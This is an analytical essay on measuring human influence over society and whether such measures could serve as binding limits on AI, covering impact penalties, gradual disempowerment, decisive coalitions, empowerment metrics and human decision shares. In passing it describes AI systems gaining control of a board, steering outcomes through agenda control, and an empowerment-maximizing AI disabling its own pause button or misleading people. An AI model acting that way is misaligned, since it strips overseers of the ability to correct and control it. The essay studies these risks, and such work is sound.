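# Measures of human influence over society as binding limits on AI

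## Why anyone would limit AI by a society-wide number

A society-wide limit on AI is a proposed safeguard against a slow loss of human influence, the degree to which what people want and choose changes what happens. Its designers would pick an aggregate indicator, a single number that summarizes a condition across a sector, a country or the world, such as the share of important decisions that people still make. They would then forbid companies and AI systems from together pushing that number past a set limit. Such a rule is a system-level constraint because it limits the total, while most safety rules limit each company or AI system separately. The case for it begins with a gap in those separate rules, which can be seen in research on how to keep a single AI system from doing needless damage.

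### Limits on a single system

An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers its score for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explained the idea with a vase and an omelette. A robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase on the shortest path, unless breaking the vase costs it something. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would save the vase and rule out the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step:

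total score = r − β · d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, and β is the weight given to that distance. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds gained by going through it, but the reward for making an omelette still outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

If the penalty uses the world as it stood at the start as its baseline, the robot loses points for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to stop them. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, a penalty of this kind led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. The remedy was to compare the actual world with one in which the agent had done nothing, so that changes caused by others appear in both worlds and cancel out. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) similarly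 describes a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise happen. To apply that test, a system needs a default world for comparison, a measure of the differences people care about, and a model that predicts what its action will do.

The cancellation is right for one agent, but it leaves the total unlimited. Suppose that 1,000 employers each install a screening program, and that each program takes over the first reading of 0.1% of a country's job applications. Together the programs have taken over every first reading in the country. But each program is compared with a world in which it alone is switched off and the other 999 still run, so it counts as changing only 0.1% of first readings and passes any test with a tolerance above that. A tighter tolerance would not help much, because it would forbid the first program as firmly as the thousandth.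 Competition shrinks the measured effect further. If a rival vendor would have sold the employer a similar program the next day, the difference from "what would otherwise happen" is close to zero.

Hiring data show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Its models scored applicants on how they played short online games. On average, the models marked 41.8% of applications "not recommended", after which a hiring manager was unlikely to consider them. Each employer had bought a tool to fill its own vacancies, each of which drew about 2,400 applications, and no employer chose the result for the whole pool. Part of that result is visible only across employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the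 models marked 4% "not recommended" for all ten, a higher rate than independent decisions would produce.

How much harm follows is open to dispute. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves just as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would. They add that having a human read your application does little for you if you still don't get the job. This is a good reply to the claim that shared screening raises unemployment, but people have still stopped making the first cut. Anyone who wants to measure human influence has to decide whether that matters when the hiring totals stay the same.

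Other papers from 2026 find the same problem well outside hiring. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a government agency that invites public comment. One fluent AI-assisted submission does no harm, but a million of them can overwhelm the agency even if each follows the rules. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that repeated reassurance and small recurring biases may weaken people's independent judgment without any clearly harmful event. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes more generally that guaranteeing the alignment of each part of a system, meaning that it acts as people intend, does not guarantee the alignment of the whole. The experiments behind that conclusion are suggestive at best because, as Großmann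 concedes, none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Großmann also expects that impact penalties, even if they reduce side effects in controlled settings, will be much harder to apply in open social ones.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

None of this shows that the total would be dangerous. The best-known argument that it would comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers, officials and the willing cooperation of nearly everyone else. This dependence steers these systems, as well as voting and shopping, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. If AI does the work more cheaply, the dependence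 weakens, and so does the pressure to treat people well. They call the result gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence through many small, individually reasonable transfers of work and decisions to AI.

Firms and governments that keep humans in place are outcompeted by those that don't, so people can keep losing influence even while every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. For Kulveit and colleagues, the closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income more than on taxes and so has less need to listen to its citizens. They also expect losses of influence in one area to spread to others. A company that grows rich by automating has more money to influence the rules on automation, and a state that supports its unemployed citizens out of AI profits gains power over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes. In the extreme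 case, people might permanently lose the ability to secure even food and shelter.

Ordinary statistics would give little warning when people lose influence over society. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which output grows, crime falls and public services improve while people's say in all of it shrinks. Nor is anyone responsible for noticing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (June 2026) describes humanity as a whole as having no seat of authority, no explicit goals and no control loop that anyone designed, so control can be lost gradually through local delegations that are often rational. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go undetected until authority has already been lost. It also calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly,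 and without a clear definition the concept would be hard to write into a rule.

The argument is a forecast, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In Kulveit and colleagues' forecast, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organize, and fight over it, and such conflict can slow or reverse a trend. There is some sign of that already, as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented the idea to a general audience in October 2026. The objection seems right as a criticism of the forecast's confidence, but its effect on the case for a limit is less clear. If people are going to resist anyway, a binding limit may be unnecessary, and its drawbacks would remain. But people resist what they can perceive, and a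 published figure for lost influence would give them something to organize around.

### The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several quantities in the economy, culture and politics to find out whether the drift is happening. The table lists the main ones, with the direction of change that would suggest a loss of human influence. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year.

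| Area | Indicator | Sign of lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor share: the part of national income that pays for human work | Falls |
| Economy | AI share of GDP: the part of output that comes from AI systems, as a category separate from human labor and other capital | Rises |
| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make | Rises |
| Economy | Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | Rises |
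| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people primarily create | Falls |
| Culture | Number and depth of personal relationships between people and AI | Rises |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it | Rises |
| Politics | Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces | Rises |
| Politics | Effect of elections and other democratic mechanisms on outcomes | Falls |

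Only the last row comes close to measuring influence itself. Several of the others measure how much AI does, which could rise even as people get more of what they want, just as a manager with a large staff may have more influence than one who does everything alone. Legislation also grows more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this, and they list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question.

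### Watching, triggering and forbidding

They offer these indicators for monitoring. They also leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie, and they treat restrictions on AI separately, as measures that will probably serve mostly as stopgaps. Making an indicator binding is a further step, and how large a step depends on what a government does with the number.

A society-wide number may be used only for monitoring. For example, a statistical office might publish the fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes, and people would argue about it. An error of a few points does limited damage because the next release can correct it.

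A society-wide number could trigger an inquiry, a public hearing or a temporary pause when it reaches a certain level. US guidance on employment discrimination already uses a number this way. If a hiring procedure selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the group it selects most often, and the gap is statistically significant, the result can prompt an investigation, which may still clear the employer. The pymetrics data show that an aggregate can mislead even when it is used only to trigger an investigation. Over all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above four-fifths. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position, as the guidance requires, it fell below the threshold for Black applicants in about one position in ten. A national average of human influence could similarly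 hide sectors where little of it remains.

A government may instead set a limit that the number must not cross. Once the number reaches that limit, someone has to stop a profitable activity, even if that activity did no harm. This is the omelette problem at the scale of a country. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a constraint because a constraint applies however large the benefit of breaking it. People who favor a hard limit want that rigidity because, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, each further delegation to AI will seem worthwhile to whoever makes it. But if the indicator is poor, the law would block harmless uses of AI and allow harmful ones.

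A legally binding indicator is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistic to lose its meaning once rewards or punishments depend on it. People who have to answer for the figure find ways to change it without changing the condition it is supposed to measure.

In an AI training experiment that Großmann cites, stronger optimization of a stand-in for the real goal first improved performance on that goal and then made it worse. Similarly, a firm required to maintain a minimum level of human decision-making could meet the requirement without giving humans real influence, by paying a clerk to approve whatever the AI proposes. People have gamed official statistics in similar ways.

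A working limit therefore needs answers to the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. What should the number stand for, given that a person can have work without influence and influence without work?
2. Which decisions are consequential enough to count, and what share of them do humans make or review?
3. When a human reviews a decision, how often does the review catch a mistake?
4. How closely does the labor share follow people's power over the economy?
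5. Who can change the course of institutions and capital in practice, as well as on paper?
6. What did people do when governments turned other society-wide statistics into binding targets?
7. Where should the line be, and what happens on the day the figure crosses it?
8. How much of the total does each firm, and each AI system, have to answer for?
9. Which losses of influence could such a limit prevent, and which would it miss?

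## Deciding what the number should stand for

An indicator of human influence could track three things. Presence, the easiest to count, is how much of a process people still take part in. Influence is their effect on the result. Recoverability is their ability to take the process back if they come to dislike how an AI runs it. The three often rise and fall together, but each can fall while the other two stay steady.

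Suppose the loan officers at a bank stop reading applications and instead write lending rules that an AI program applies. Their presence drops to almost nothing, but if they tighten a rule, the bank refuses more loans within a day, and they still know how to read an application if the program fails. At a second bank, the officers sign every decision but have only ninety seconds for each, so they approve whatever the program proposes. They are present in every case without influencing the outcome, although the bank could restore their judgment next week by giving them more time. At a third bank, the officers study every case and often overrule the program. But they work from its summaries, nobody has trained a new officer to use the original documents in years, and the vendor keeps the records in a format that only its own software can open. These officers have both presence and influence,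 but they would not find out what they had lost until they tried to work without the program.

The first bank shows why a fall in human presence need not be a loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. It also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI can disrupt the means people use to get what they want. An indicator that assumed a fixed total of influence, and counted whatever AI had not yet acquired as human, would miss such losses.

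The other two banks match distinctions that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw for society as a whole in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They point out that people could keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence. They also distinguish how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that people avoid losing it for good. People could have a lot of influence now and still be likely to lose it permanently.

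Recoverability is hard to observe because it concerns something people have not yet tried to do. Two mathematical models from 2026 suggest that it could also fall abruptly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. Accurate AI advice gives people less reason to do the learning that maintains the shared knowledge. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and the stock of knowledge has a tipping point. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reaches a similar threshold by assuming that learning takes both existing skill and practice, and that people forget what they do not use. These thresholds depend heavily on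 the models' assumptions, so a regulator cannot use either paper to determine where the danger begins. But the papers do suggest that a slow, steady decline in practice is poor evidence that skills will also decline slowly. A drill would test recoverability more directly. People would run the process without the AI for a day and record what goes wrong, much as a hospital tests its backup generator.

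### Who can settle a decision

Influence has to be defined as something people can count. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer such a definition for group decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organization RAND. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a decision when they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

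A five-member board that decides by majority shows what the metrics add to a head count. Any three members can carry a vote, so the board has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. The table compares a board of three humans and two AIs with the same board after a third AI replaces one of the humans.

| | 3 humans, 2 AIs | 2 humans, 3 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of seats | 60% | 40% |
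| Size of a minimal coalition | 3 | 3 |
| Minimal coalitions of three humans | 1 | 0 |
| Minimal coalitions of two humans and one AI | 6 | 3 |
| Minimal coalitions of one human and two AIs | 3 | 6 |
| Minimal coalitions of three AIs | 0 | 1 |
| Humans can win alone | Yes | No |
| AIs can win alone | No | Yes |

The AIs now control the board because they can outvote the humans on everything, even though the human share of seats fell by only a third. The coalitions are the same size as before, and nine of the ten still contain a human. Only the tenth, which consists entirely of AIs, shows the change in control. A limit on the human share of seats would therefore have to be set exactly where the majority changes, which depends on the voting rule.

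Counting coalitions shows who could win, but not who usually does. Suppose the two AIs on the first board run on the same model and always vote alike, while each human votes independently and is equally likely to go either way. The AIs then need only one of the three humans to agree with them, which happens seven times in eight. Each human is on the winning side only five times in eight. So AIs with a minority of the seats can get their way most of the time if they vote as a bloc.

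Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in deciding. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power, as the third AI did on the board. Agenda control is power over which options reach the people who choose. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

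An AI that controls the agenda can decide the outcome even when humans hold all five seats. Suppose the AI picks two options from a hundred and the board votes between them. Presence is complete, and every decisive coalition is entirely human. But singling out one option from a hundred takes between six and seven yes-or-no answers, and the board supplies only one. Now suppose that all five members would rank the hundred options in the same order, and that the AI favors the one they would rank 99th. If it pairs that option with the one they would rank last, the board will unanimously choose the AI's favorite, however long and freely it debates.

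The same arrangement would be harmless if the AI had picked the two options the board would have ranked highest. Human staff routinely draw up shortlists, and few boards could study a hundred proposals properly. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor could take a random sample of the discarded options and ask the board to compare them with the winner. If members often preferred a discarded option, the AI would in effect be making the decision through its choice of shortlist. It would also help if the board could reject both options and ask for more, provided that it sometimes did.

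In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The five-seat board would reach this state if one AI's vote settled everything. But a board of five humans that can act only by unanimous vote also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all five members. To tell these cases apart, we need to know who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave an end state that AI controlled: the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and AI would be difficult to remove from so many institutions at once.

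The model's main weakness as the basis for a rule is that someone must first establish who really decides. That is easy for a board with written voting rules, but much harder for a ministry where a deputy's memo usually settles the matter, or for a market where nobody votes. Boudreaux suggests watching trends that are easier to record, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is ambiguous because it falls both when people stop paying attention and when the AI gets better. It also doesn't measure agenda control, since a board that sees only two options has nothing to override.

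### Measuring power in bits

Researchers who study artificial agents measure influence by how much an agent's actions can change its future, rather than by votes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. In a world without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A thermostat with eight settings that produce eight temperatures gives its owner 3 bits of empowerment. If someone cuts the wire, the owner can still turn the dial, but all eight settings lead to the same temperature and empowerment drops to 0.

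This already separates presence from influence, but it gives equal weight to results that people care about and results they do not. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals into the definition by treating power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over goals R of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present situation, and R is a goal, expressed as a score for each situation the agent might be in. V\*(s, R) is the total score the agent would collect by pursuing that goal as well as possible, with later scores discounted by the factor γ. Subtracting R(s) removes the score for starting in s, and the fraction in front keeps the total on a steady scale. Suppose every situation has a random score between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place has power 1/2, the average score of a single place. An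 agent that can freely choose which of two places to settle in has power 2/3, the average of the better of two random scores. With three places it has 3/4, so each extra option adds less than the last.

Both measures face the objection that options are useless to someone who cannot find the right one. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI handing you a remote control to the universe with unlabeled buttons. You could reach every outcome, but you would not be particularly empowered. Turner and colleagues themselves recognized this problem, using the example of a lottery in which some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. Their remedy is to replace the best possible course of action in the formula with the best one the agent knows about. Under the revised measure, labeling the buttons increases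 a person's power without changing what the buttons do.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built human error into the measure from the start. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate the probability V(g) that the person would achieve it, given the person's knowledge, habits and mistakes. They then combine the probabilities:

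X = sum over goals of V(g)^ζ, and power = log₂ X

X is the effective number of goals the person can reach. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable choices count for more than gambles. With ζ = 2, a sure choice between two outcomes gives X = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which together have four possible outcomes, gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

The measure also implies, less obviously, that an AI can increase or decrease people's influence by shortlisting options for them, depending on how short it makes the list. Heitzig and Potham model a person who usually picks the action that serves the goal but is more likely to slip as the menu grows. If β stands for how accurately the person chooses, the menu that gives the most power has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. A menu of 19 puts about 5.3 goals effectively within the person's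 reach, compared with about 2.8 for a menu of 100 and about 1.8 for a menu of 2. On these assumptions, an AI that cut a hundred options to nineteen would nearly double the effective number of goals within reach, while the shortlist of two would reduce it by about a third. The exact figures depend on β, which nobody has measured for a board of directors, but the general pattern is still useful.

Heitzig and Potham developed the measure as a goal for an AI system to pursue, and they acknowledge its possible side effects. While increasing a person's power, the system might acquire even more power itself. It might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. If it judged itself very useful to people, it might disable its own pause button, since people who pause it lose its help. Doing so would raise measured power but lower recoverability. A statistical office that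 only recorded the measure would not create these incentives directly, but a company that had to keep the figure high might.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) is the most direct test so far of how far such measures can diverge. It compares two interfaces that an AI could offer a person who has three moves and one of four goals. The first is a board of seven working switches that have no bearing on any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second takes the person to whichever goal they choose, but it allows only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would never achieve their goal.

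In a second example, people's wishes affect the outcome, but in the wrong direction. A person has two possible goals, and one interface delivers the goal they want 90% of the time. Another interface has the connections swapped, so pursuing either goal yields the other. Someone watching the results could infer what the person wanted equally well in both cases, and the person's choices make just as much difference, but with the swapped interface the person never gets what they want. An indicator of influence therefore has to record whether people's choices bring about what they wanted, as well as whether those choices change anything.

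Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a figure that an operator could calculate from a deployed system's records. It depends on p, how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing, and q, how often they would achieve it by chance.

score = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose people call a government help line with one of four requests. If staff handled calls at random, 25% of callers would get what they called for, and the score would be 0. If 90% do, the score is about 1.4 bits out of a possible 2. But if none do, the score is about 0.4, because a system that always avoids what callers want is still responding to what they want, so the success rate would have to appear beside the score. The operator would also need to know what each caller wanted, and the result covers only requests on the list. This could work for a single service, but it is far from a measure for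 a whole country.

### Help and displacement

Adoption figures, which include several of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose, are much easier to collect. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, many will see that as valuable help, and they may be right. Boudreaux describes such help in the RAND interview, saying AI lets him build apps and simulations he never thought he could make.

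Two software companies could both have AI write all their code, making AI adoption 100% at each. At the first, a product manager decides what the software should do, tries the result and sends it back until it does that. At the second, an AI proposes each new feature and the manager agrees. If the managers changed their minds, the first company's product would change, but the second's might not. An investigator could test this by having managers ask to reverse a sample of decisions, then checking how many reversals reached the customer.

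A measure of human influence should not count every instance of following advice as a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real conversations with AI, treats deference as neither a problem in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. A patient who follows a good doctor's recommendation, for example, still gets what they want. But the paper warns that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. In that case, people would still be involved throughout, and adopting AI would look like a success.

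The forum post recommends adding other evidence to adoption figures, including interviews, people's own reports of feeling disempowered, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are only rubber-stamping. It also suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do. On this view, an artist who can realize a particular vision is empowered, while someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results is closer to a curator. Prediction is probably the more useful addition for a binding limit, because an auditor can score it. Boudreaux expects that losing agency might feel like convenience or relief, so in self-reports, people who had lost a good deal of it might say that all was well.

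### Which humans

Suppose one person gives instructions to all three AIs on the second board, which has two humans and three AIs. Every vote then traces back to a human, so an indicator of whether humans or AIs were in charge could show 100% human control. But that person commands three of the five votes and can settle everything alone. This is Moon and Boudreaux's end state, a single coalition that is decisive for every choice, with no AI in it. If the same person commanded all the AI systems in a country, the human share could stay at 100% while almost everyone lost their influence.

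The word "human" in an indicator doesn't specify which humans are meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes the general point that one group can have control of a situation when another has lost it. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that their scale from 0 to 1 does not specify how influence is distributed among people.

The distribution of influence matters even when nobody is trying to seize control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI assistant that helps one person on a small grid while a bystander pursues their own goals. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. The highest rate came from an assistant that inferred the user's goals and could freeze the bystander in place, probably because it treated the bystander's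 movements as interference. An assistant trained to empower both people raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced it, but the user achieved less.

These percentages describe five-by-five grids and will not apply to an economy, but the same measurement problem arises there. If every vendor reported how much influence its product gave its customers, all the reports could be favorable while most people lost influence, because each customer is also a bystander when other people use their assistants.

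One remedy is to count how many people effectively hold influence. A simple way to do this is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares, as economists do for market shares and political scientists do for party systems. If five people each have 20% of the influence, the effective number is 5. If one has 96% and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.1, although all five still have some influence. A fall in this number would indicate concentration that could not be detected from the human share.

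The count is informative only alongside a measure of how much influence there is to share, because a thousand people with equal shares of a trivial decision would score 1,000. It would also give a low score to a parliament, in which a few hundred people decide for millions. A parliament is acceptable to most of those millions because they can vote its members out. The count should reflect this, perhaps by treating people who can remove a decision-maker as sharing in the decision-maker's influence.

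Heitzig and Potham instead build the concern for distribution into the total. Leaving aside an adjustment for changes over time, they give each person a score of −1/X, where X is again the effective number of goals within reach, and add up the scores. Two people with two options each score −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person's score becomes −1, and the total stays below −1 however many options the other person gains, so no gain to the powerful can make up for taking away someone's last choice. If the measure simply added up bits, a million options for one person and a single option for the other would give a total of about 20 bits, ten times the 2 bits of the equal pair. Choosing either formula means making a decision about fairness, and a legislature would have to make that decision openly.

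### Judging an indicator

Of the three things an indicator might track, influence comes closest to what people stand to lose. Presence is easier to measure, but it can overstate or understate influence, as the first two banks showed. Recoverability needs a separate score because averaging it with the other two would hide its decline. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 out of 100, for example, average 63. Applying the limit to the lowest of the three scores would avoid this problem but make the limit harder to meet.

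A proposed indicator can be tried against cases like these before anyone writes it into law:

- People hand over the work but can still change the result. The figure should hold steady.
- People keep their seats, but an AI picks the only two options they see, and they would have preferred many of those it discarded. The figure should fall.
- AIs gain the one vote that lets them win alone. The figure should drop sharply, even if the head count barely changes.
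- People get a hundred more options and no way to tell which is which. The figure should not rise.
- People's choices affect the outcome but do not bring them what they were after. The figure should be low.
- People lose the skills or records they would need to run the process themselves. Some published figure should fall, even if today's results are good.
- One person takes command of all the AI systems. The figure should fall for everyone else.
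- An AI helps its users by getting in the way of other people. The figure should include those other people.

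## Counting the share of consequential decisions that humans make or review

The human decision share is the fraction of consequential decisions that humans make or review. A statistical office could calculate it like this:

human decision share = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here i runs over every consequential decision in a period, and wᵢ is the weight of decision i. The term hᵢ is 1 if a human made or reviewed the decision and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, the formula is a simple count. To use the formula, the office has to define what a decision is, say which decisions are consequential, choose the weights, say what counts as human, and collect the records.

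Suppose that in one year a bank's software makes 1,000,000 fraud checks on payments of $50 each. Loan officers review 10,000 loans of $20,000 each that the software has proposed, and the board makes 10 decisions worth $50 million each. Humans made or reviewed 10,010 of the 1,010,010 decisions, or about 1%. Those decisions covered $700 million of the $750 million total, or about 93%. If a law required a human share of at least 50%, the bank would meet it by value but not by count.

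Both figures also combine decisions that humans made with decisions they only reviewed. By value, humans made 67% of the bank's decisions and reviewed another 27%. By count, they made or reviewed 1%, and nearly all of that was review. An office should publish the two shares separately, because a review adds human influence only if the reviewer actually examines the decision.

### What counts as one decision

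Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published two large studies that count in different units. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts tool calls, which are single actions that an AI agent takes through other software, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic sampled 998,481 calls by agents that its customers had built and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

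As Anthropic acknowledges, sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that take many steps. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. If one coding agent makes 900 supervised calls and 100 other agents make one unsupervised call each, humans supervise 90% of the calls but only about 1% of the agents.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions in a sense closer to the ordinary one. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, and what code to write), and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions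 and 20% of the execution decisions.

Those two averages do not determine an overall human share, which also depends on how finely the classifier divides the work and how much weight each decision gets. In a session with 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, split between the person and Claude in the average proportions, the person makes 7.5 of the 25, or 30%. If the classifier had divided the same execution work into 60 smaller decisions, the person's share would be 24%. If each planning decision in the original session counted ten times as much as an execution decision, the share would be 56%.

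The study also excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Excluding them is reasonable for research on how people work with an agent, but a society-wide indicator would have to include these sessions because human involvement is likely to be lowest in them.

A rule could avoid some of these problems by defining a decision as one result for whoever it affects. A loan application would count as one decision, however many steps the bank took to answer it. Inside an organization, the unit could be a formal act such as adopting a budget or releasing a product. Counting by result works less well for open-ended tasks like writing software, where a single program may take thousands of choices.

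### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision greatly affects someone's life, rights, money or safety, or an institution's direction. Existing laws cover effects on individuals better than effects on institutions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand that a human step in. The comparison here uses the original text, not the new wording that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

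Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence defines a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law covers AI that makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in it, so adding a human signature does not exempt a system. Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, while a broader rewrite was under debate. The 2024 definition is a useful model, but the law in force in December 2026 may differ.

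Neither text would count the bank's board decisions, because both concern effects on particular people. A vote to close two hundred branches might affect more people than any loan decision, but it does not decide any one customer's application. The closest thing to a list of institutional decisions comes from research on AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI is taking over AI research and development (R&D). One metric tracks AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams, or releasing a model. The paper leaves each company to work out its own full list of such decisions.

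| Text | Which decisions it covers | How much AI involvement it takes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The decision is solely automated |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Those that significantly affect access to eight kinds of goods and services | AI makes the decision or is a substantial factor |
| Chan and colleagues | High-stakes choices in AI research and development | Any, with staff describing the kind and degree |

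For a binding limit, a list like Colorado's is probably better than a general test of significance, because two auditors are more likely to reach the same total. But it can be very unclear what a list covers. Colorado's law exempts anti-fraud software that doesn't use facial recognition, unless the software makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. If the bank's fraud checks fall outside the definition, only the loans count, and the human share is 100%. If blocking a payment counts as denying a financial service, the million checks count too, and the share is about 1%.

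### Choosing the weights

A simple count lets the fastest process determine the result. If a trading firm's software placed a billion orders a year, those orders would outweigh the decisions of every hospital and court in a national average. Weighting decisions by the money involved corrects for this, but it also makes one board decision count as much as 2,500 loans and a rich person's mortgage count more than a poor person's. It gives little weight to a blocked $50 payment, which may matter a great deal to someone buying medicine.

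The table applies four weighting rules to the bank, then shows what happens if the software takes over all the loans and the officers stop reviewing them. The last row assumes that each board decision affects 100,000 people and every other decision affects one.

| Weight given to each decision | Human share now | After AI takes over all loans |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| Money at stake | 93% | 67% |
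| Money at stake, up to $20,000 | 80% | 0.08% |
| People affected | 50.2% | 49.8% |

Under a 50% limit with full money weights, the bank could remove people from all its lending and still comply. If decisions were weighted by people affected, that removal would barely change the figure. The cap works much better here because it stops ten large decisions from outweighing ten thousand ordinary ones, but it also gives the board's decisions almost no weight. If the software took over those decisions instead of the loans, the capped figure would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

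An alternative is to fix the weight of each type of decision for a time, as consumer price indexes do with a basket of goods. A legislature could give fraud checks 10% of the total weight, loans 45% and board decisions 45%. The bank would score 90% now and 45% after automating either its loans or its board's decisions. If the number of fraud checks doubled, the weighted score would stay the same, while the simple count would fall by half.

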